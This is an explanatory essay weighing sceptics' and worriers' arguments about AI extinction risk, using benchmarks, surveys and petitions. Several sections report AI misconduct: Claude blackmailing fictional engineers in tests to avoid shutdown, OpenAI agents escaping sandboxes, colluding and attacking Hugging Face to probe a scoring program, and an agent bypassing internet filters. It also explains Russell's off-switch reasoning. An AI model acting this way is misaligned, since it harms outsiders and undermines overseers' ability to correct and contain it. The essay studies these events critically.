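Andrew Ng helped start Google's neural-network research group, Google Brain, and the online teaching company Coursera. In a television interview in September 2026, he called fears of human extinction "much more science fiction than science", as reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. In the 2026 interview, he accepted that AI brings real risks, including in cybersecurity. In a post from the spring of 2026, Ng wrote that he respected the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them.

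Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more limited claim. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto over whether AI research poses an existential threat. She argued that the scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Her claim is about the evidence, so it leaves open the possibility that better evidence will appear.

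Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with him there, set out the most developed sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They separate three things that forecasters often treat as one: making a model more capable, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. The last is slow, especially where mistakes can kill people, so they expect society to have time to adapt. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals speculative, though not impossible.

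Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting a number on the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they pointed out that there are no past AI extinctions to count and no tested theory to derive a probability from, so any figure is only the forecaster's personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. In September 2026 he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, and that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton infers from this uncertainty that people should be cautious, while Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on such a figure and should prefer measures that help whatever the true risk is. Both conclusions depend on how much harm the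 restrictions would do, as well as on the uncertainty.

Some critics object mainly to the priority that extinction gets. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) opposed it, arguing that it neglected today's misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

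LeCun and Ng say the risk is near zero, so they need a reason why catastrophe cannot happen or why people would certainly prevent it. Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor need only show that the existing evidence is weak, but they should then change their minds more readily when the evidence changes. Narayanan and Kapoor have partly said when they would. In late 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts very rapid progress. One was that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Their main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether it will.

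### What language models were not supposed to do

LeCun's best-known reason for not worrying is that today's systems lack something essential. In 2024 he illustrated this by comparing the data a child and a language model learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, nearly all of it about the physical world. That is more than fifty times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that the largest language models of the time had learned from.

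The arithmetic is right, but it measures the amount of data, not how much can be learned from it. Each moment of vision is nearly the same as the last, so most of those bytes are redundant. Children born blind take in far less data and still learn to reason as well as sighted children. The comparison does support the weaker claim that text is a poor source of some kinds of knowledge, such as how a cup behaves when someone nudges it.

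He also gave a mathematical argument, in lectures from 2023. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose that each token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 tries. LeCun concluded that small improvements could not fix such models and that researchers would abandon them. Fortune (2023) summed up his forecast in the phrase "a passing fad".

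The formula predicts that language models should almost always fail on long tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, tests this fairly directly. It records how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

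An agent that works on such a task writes many thousands of tokens. It succeeds because errors do not have to be permanent, as the formula assumes. A model can run its program, find that it fails, and go back to correct it. METR's tasks suit such correction because a program either works or does not, and the horizon is only the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Even so, the claim that errors must pile up until long work becomes hopeless has not held up.

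Another test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the games in March 2026, it found that no leading model scored above 1 per cent. Its September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September that Epoch considers this tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer tell the best models apart.

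| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (best model at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, on a corrected set of 43 problems) |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that feeds a model information and manages its memory. This harness used features that OpenAI had designed. People deploy models with harnesses, so the danger or usefulness of a system depends on what the model and harness can do together, though a sceptic can fairly say that some of the intelligence is in the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that the result amounts to human-level general intelligence.

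Mitchell's doubts are harder to settle with a score, because she has long asked whether models solve puzzles the way people do. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles built around simple ideas, such as "inside" or "same", and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. The best models could match people's accuracy when the puzzles came as text, but they often stated rules that relied on surface features of the examples, and such rules can fail when the puzzle changes. Because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are new to the player, high scores on it weaken this worry, but they don't remove it.

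### The physical world

LeCun's claim about physical understanding has held up better. He wants to build a world model instead, a system that predicts what will happen if someone or something acts. His version is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. It converts its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel of the next video frame, which leaves out details like reflections and texture. A robot can then use the model to test possible movements before making one.

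The results are promising but modest. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), it completed between 65 and 80 per cent of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, though the experiments took place in controlled laboratories. LeCun and colleagues followed it in October 2026 with a version that plans on several levels, using the upper level's predictions as goals for the level below. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described preprints by researchers close to LeCun as evidence that current world models remain brittle.

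Another preprint, from November 2026, shows a limit of LeCun's own approach. Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku considered a boat that an unknown current pushes off course. They proved that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot determine where the boat would have ended up in the same current if it had steered differently, however much data the model has, as Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) explains. Their remedy uses the observed outcome to work out the effect of the current and needs no further training. In four simulated environments, it raised the share of variation that the model could explain from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent. It is not yet known whether the remedy works outside simulators.

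LeCun may well be right that AI needs world models to run a kitchen or a factory, but a system without them could still be dangerous. Hinton lists ways an AI could do enormous harm without a body, including persuading people, designing viruses and attacking computer networks. All of these mostly involve language, code and symbols, where the models have advanced fastest.

The 2026 results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less than LeCun's, because theirs never depended much on the models' limits. They agreed with Kokotajlo that models would soon reach the top of most benchmarks. They argue that a capable system has no power until people give it some, and that people hand over important decisions slowly. The results do not contradict this. Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where adoption is not slow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed to early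 signs of AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. If that process runs far ahead of the rest of the economy, slow adoption by hospitals and banks will offer little protection.

In 2023, LeCun could dismiss extinction risk partly because AI systems were weak. By October 2026, they had done several of the things he had said they could not do, but his estimate of the risk had not changed. That is consistent only if his other arguments are enough to support that estimate.

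### Would a machine want to take over?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have that urge because they descend from social animals that competed for mates and rank. Machines have no such history, so they will have only the drives their makers build into them.

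The usual reply is that an AI could resist being switched off without any urge to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is dead. If an agent cares only about finishing a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance of someone switching it off first, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time by leaving the switch alone. If disabling the switch carries a 2 per cent risk of spoiling the task, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time by doing so. Even without fear or ambition, it will therefore disable the switch. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and secrecy, because they help with almost any goal.

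LeCun answers that designers would add a rule against an AI interfering with its off switch. In the architecture he proposed in 2022, a system searches for actions that achieve its goal without breaking built-in guardrails. Such a rule solves the problem of the switch, but designers would also have to foresee that the system might copy itself elsewhere or mislead the person holding the switch. They cannot list in advance every way it could avoid being shut down, and a system that searches better than its designers do is likely to find the ways they missed.

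Some evidence now bears on the argument that AI will not protect itself because it did not evolve. Anthropic found that in certain test scenarios its Claude model would try to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid a shutdown (Fortune, 2026). This shows that self-protective behaviour can appear in a machine that never evolved. Because the engineers were fictional and the scenarios staged, it does not show that Claude has a lasting wish to survive. One likely reason for the behaviour is that language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve and whose stories often feature characters fighting for their lives. The argument from evolution would apply better to a system that had not learned from human beings.

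In a 2019 New York Times essay, Mitchell raised a different objection. She doubted that a machine could be more intelligent than people and still carry out an order so literally that it destroyed them, because anything that intelligent would understand what the order meant. This is a good answer to stories about machines that misunderstand a request, but it does not cover a machine that understands the request perfectly and has learned to pursue something else, just as an embezzler can know what the employer wants and still steal.

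Despite their public quarrel, Bengio agrees with LeCun that designers can leave drives out of an AI system. He proposes a core system with no agenda, which would only make honest predictions and could then oversee more active systems. But Fortune notes that most frontier laboratories are instead building agents that pursue goals. LeCun thinks sensible engineers will naturally choose the harmless design, whereas Bengio sees it as an unfinished research project that most of the industry is not working on.

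### Engineering, and the break-in at Hugging Face

Engineers made flying safe by building aircraft, studying the crashes and changing the designs, and LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way. He has compared calls for strict rules on future AI with someone in 1925 demanding rules for jet airliners. Ng likewise wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Narayanan and Kapoor would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install cut-offs that work even if the system misbehaves.

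An engineer can take an aircraft's jet engine apart and see how it works. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI developers, by contrast, grow neural networks through training and cannot inspect what a network plans to do. They also think a mistake with a system more capable than people would leave nobody able to learn from it. The engineering argument depends on failures that are visible, limited in scale and slow enough for repairs to keep up.

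A failure that researchers could study happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He said such incidents were totally preventable and that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also blamed OpenAI's management.

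METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published a brief report in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They were not seeking power, and stealing the answers was apparently not their main purpose.

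Both accounts describe a failure of containment, and METR's finding about motive doesn't support the idea of machines plotting against humanity. The accounts disagree about whether the agents did what they were asked. OpenAI had asked them to do well on a test, but it had not asked them to coordinate with each other or to attack another company. If this still counts as obedience, then obedient agents can seriously harm outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, as Russell's coffee robot illustrates. There is no malice in LeCun's reading, but the people who warn about extinction had not based their argument on malice.

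Other evidence supports his point about bad engineering. Later that July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Competent staff could have prevented the breaches without any new science.

What happened after the break-in is a better test of the claim that engineers learn from failures. OpenAI temporarily slowed its work, paused its largest planned training run and tightened its controls, which is how iteration should work. But it took OpenAI until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 20 September, after two months of repairs, another OpenAI agent got round the filters on its internet access during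 training, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This suggests that the systems were finding gaps faster than OpenAI was closing them. One recurrence does not prove that engineering cannot solve the problem, since early aircraft also kept crashing.

The incident also exposes a gap in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give people time to notice faults, but the incident happened while OpenAI's agents were still in testing, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to adopt them. However, the missing safeguards were the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

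OpenAI described the break-in as a "warning shot". According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, Amodei called it a pivotal event and used it to argue for pacing. His argument is itself about engineering, since he wants capabilities to grow slowly enough for monitoring and security to keep up. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. LeCun and Amodei could agree on all the facts about the sandboxes and still disagree about whether the companies can fix them while racing. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks they cannot, and wants an indefinite international moratorium.

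### Who gains from the rules?

LeCun fears concentrated control of AI more than human extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger," he said in remarks quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), because people will get most of their information through AI. Capture here means that dominant companies shape regulation to suit themselves and keep smaller rivals out.

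The dispute centres on open-weight models. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. On 22 November 2026 LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to get open models outlawed and keep AI under his own control. LeCun compared this with the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, but NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* notes that a press was printing Arabic in Aleppo in 1706 and that historians have questioned some accounts of the ban. The article also quotes Amodei's statement of July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities.

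Ng makes the same charge against several companies. In a December 2025 letter, carried in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that firms training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including open-source developers, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors. The investor Steve Eisman says that AI companies have nothing to protect their business from competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will bring regulation.

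A company's motive is a good reason to check its claims, but not to reject them. Commercial motives also explain only some of the warnings, since Bengio and Hinton do not run AI companies that compete with open models. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. He insisted that colleagues who feared extinction were sincere and that their warnings were not a marketing stunt. Some sceptics have commercial motives too, as investors have put a billion dollars into LeCun's alternative to language models.

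LeCun has given two explanations of Amodei's warnings that are hard to reconcile. In October he called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes the warnings. In November he described the warnings as a long campaign to get rivals' models outlawed, which implies that they are calculated. A sincere belief can also be profitable, but neither explanation shows whether the belief is true.

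The stronger part of the argument, which doesn't depend on motives, is that even if extinction risk is real, rules that only the largest companies can meet would leave a few people in charge of a very powerful technology. Many who fear extinction share this concern. Kokotajlo warned that success in controlling such systems would create "the most intense concentration of power in human history", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few providers creates single points of failure, and that wide access helps defenders too.

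Amodei's strongest answer, which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, is that a company can monitor the use of a model it keeps on its own servers, change the model or withdraw access, but can do none of this once it has published the weights. He conceded that the open models of that time posed little risk. The harm a mistake could do therefore depends on how dangerous the best open model is, which changes with every release. Evidence from 2023 that open models were harmless is a poor guide to the models of 2026, and a rule that suits the most capable models could be pointless for the rest.

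### Does fear itself do harm?

LeCun told Forlini that it was "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to say that AI could kill everyone, because it terrified the public. He also called it the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that LeCun had made a similar complaint about predictions of mass unemployment, which he said were making high school students depressed.

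Ng stresses lost benefits. In 2026 he argued that fearmongering, including exaggerated claims about data centres' water use, had slowed American adoption of AI. According to NetEase, he said in particular that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons had "no basis in fact". The two technologies do differ greatly, since AI has everyday uses such as writing software. But the arguments of test-ban opponents and AI sceptics can still be compared, because the comparison is about how scientists dispute a danger.

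Fear of AI can plausibly cause harm, and some of that harm is visible inside the industry. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that employees of leading laboratories and of Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared what their work might do. LeCun sees "paranoia" in followers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risk seriously, and thinks it leads them to make bad decisions. He may be right about some of them. But the people in distress include those who know the newest systems best, and they could be reacting to what they have seen.

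The harm that fear causes matters for how people should talk about a risk, but not for how large the risk is, and if the warnings are correct, reassurance would do far more harm. In April 2026, LeCun told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Bengio, Hinton or himself about AI's effect on jobs, and to ask economists who had spent their careers on the question, as quoted in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*. That is a useful standard, but no equivalent profession exists for extinction by AI. No AI researcher has ever observed such an event, and this objection applies as much to LeCun's certainty as to Hinton's 10 per cent estimate.

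Warnings can also come before anyone has checked the evidence behind them. In November 2026 Wang, under whom Meta had turned to the language models that LeCun rejects, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. Nobody had yet verified the proof when Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

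## How many experts stand on each side?

The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are split two to one over extinction risk, with LeCun in the minority. This doesn't show what AI researchers in general think. If 95 per cent of a field of 20,000 researchers agreed, the other 5 per cent would still be 1,000 people, enough to supply an eminent opponent for every hearing and television debate. Debate organisers usually invite one speaker for each side, so the audience sees an even split whether the field divides 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

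Famous people's estimates of the risk are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects them from secondary sources, and they run from less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control an AI more capable than people. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include any permanent loss of human control. The periods and conditions differ too, so an average of the three estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) would be meaningless. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, gave more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation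 or coordinated slowdown.

### Surveying the field

A survey can do better by putting the same question to everyone in a defined group. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. She and her colleagues write to people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the second in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). They ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

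| Year of survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | |
| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% | |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this version | Chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% |
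| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |

The median, or middle answer, doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of the researchers in the latest round gave 10 per cent or more. If a few in every hundred had said 5 instead, the median might not have moved at all.

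The spread of estimates matters more than either figure. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The size of each side therefore depends on the cutoff. If a sceptic is anyone at 1 per cent or below, about a quarter of the respondents are sceptics, far more than a fringe. LeCun's figure is a hundred times lower than 1 per cent, and the quartiles don't show how many researchers put the risk that low.

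Not all researchers who see a serious risk want limits. When researchers were asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. If the groups who answered the questions on risk and pace were comparable, at least 17 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more and still did not choose a slower pace. A much larger share, 72 per cent, supported more safety research.

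### Who answers, and what they think the question means

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. If those who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be roughly 34 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent in the survey. For their true share to be only 5 per cent, they would have to be about twenty times as likely to reply.

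A bias that large is hard to believe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 round on the grounds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, the largest gap the team described. The strongest evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. But the response rate that year was 15 per cent, and a smaller bias could easily move the median from 10 per cent back to 5.

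*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when the organisers of an event at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience beforehand. That is three times the mean for AI researchers in 2023, though this audience had chosen to attend.

Wording also affects the answers. In the 2024 round, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. On extinction, another team asked a question similar to AI Impacts' in 2022 and got a median of 2 per cent instead of 5.

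The question about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers a future in which people survive but lose control of their own affairs. News reports and campaigners often leave out disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that headlines reported the 2023 result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of extinction and how many of disempowerment.

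AI Impacts defines experts by where they publish, which it thinks leaves out many people at the frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have the most money at stake. The answers from December 2024 also all predate the break-in at Hugging Face and most of the recent progress in AI agents.

Two surveys are more recent, but only one came after the break-in, and neither replaces AI Impacts' series. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned and then revise their answers. The organisers ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. The method is careful, but the study counted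 losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold Hurricane Katrina passed in 2005. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. IDM contrasts the study's findings with an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction through AI this century near 3 per cent.

The other is a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, conducted online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2 per cent wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause and 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently about the same poll, that more than half favoured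 "slowing or stopping". Those who wanted to slow or pause add up to 54.9 per cent, but with so few respondents the margin of error would be about ten points either way even for a random sample. The figure is well above the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys also reached different people and asked different questions, which could explain the gap.

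Even people who take the risk seriously may worry more about something else. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9 per cent named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 20.4 per cent named AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 per cent. The 3 per cent result is compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because a person can think a disaster fairly unlikely, still consider it far too likely, and worry more about disinformation.

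Language models, which some people now consult on such questions, do not add independent opinions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The models probably repeat published surveys in their training data. Someone who asked several of them would get the false impression that researchers agree.

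Grace claims less for the surveys than headline writers do, and she does not think researchers' guesses are reliable forecasts. She thinks the surveys matter because they disproved what people used to say, that nobody who worked in AI was worried. They just as clearly disprove any claim that the whole field expects disaster.

### Counting signatures

A petition records only the people who agree, so it does not show how many disagreed, refused to sign, or never saw it.

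In May 1957 Pauling, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. Pauling then wrote to scientists abroad, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a list of 9,235 names from more than forty countries. Signing took some courage in the United States at the time. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee investigating Communist influence demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused.

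The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence that lists the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre kept it short so that people could express concern without agreeing on anything else. More than 350 people had signed it when it came out, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

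In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it was released on 28 July, and soon had 1,171. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. So did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, seven months after LeCun left the company. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now.

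Pauling's appeal had eight times as many signatures as the employees' letter, but the two numbers are not comparable. Any scientist in the world could sign the appeal, and most who did had nothing to do with weapons. Only people at a few companies could sign the employees' letter, and many of them build the systems in question. Pauling asked for a halt, while the employees asked only for the means to arrange one later. A more modest request attracts people who would disagree about the next step. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment saying that the world must coordinate to slow down, which the letter does not say. OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing.

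Opponents of restrictions have collected signatures less often. Teller and Lawrence seem never to have answered Pauling with a mass petition. They had little need for one, since they could speak directly to the President and Congress, and testing would continue unless someone stopped it.

AI sceptics have organised at least two statements. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter saying that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and calling for professional standards and properly funded regulation. More than 1,300 people signed it. In October 2023 LeCun and Ng signed a joint statement, published by the software foundation Mozilla, which argued that openness makes AI safer and warned against rushing into the wrong kind of regulation. Neither list shows how many researchers share LeCun's estimate of the risk, because the BCS letter was open to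 people in computing generally and someone who fears extinction could consistently sign the Mozilla statement.

### What the two sides disagree about

Surveys and signatures don't explain why people with the same training reach such different estimates. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons in the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured long interviews with many leading AI researchers. The study first came out in December 2025, and the revised version covers episodes up to March 2026.

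Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third reconciled the results. The models labelled every premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Koçak and her colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction risk with every pessimistic one and had the models mark where the reasoning clashed. They counted a clash as a root disagreement if it would remain after the others had been settled.

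| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests thus argued mostly about predictions and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to have AI assistants that block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and thinks the first serious failure could be the last. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether other AI systems could repair the damage after a failure.

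One host chose the study's guests, so its 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions don't show how many experts hold each view, and neither does the Turing Award split. Language models assigned the labels, though two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation. Values may also matter more than the table suggests, because the guests were discussing how large the risk is. How much risk to accept for the benefits of AI is a question of values, as it was when Teller and Pauling argued about fallout.

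If the disagreement is about causes and forecasts, evidence and discussion should narrow it. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. They brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for weeks of structured discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved much towards the other. All the worried participants were specialists in the subject, but most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The project therefore did not test a split within AI research.

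The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best was expected to close only about one point of the twenty-point gap. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent.

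## What have governments done about the split among AI scientists?

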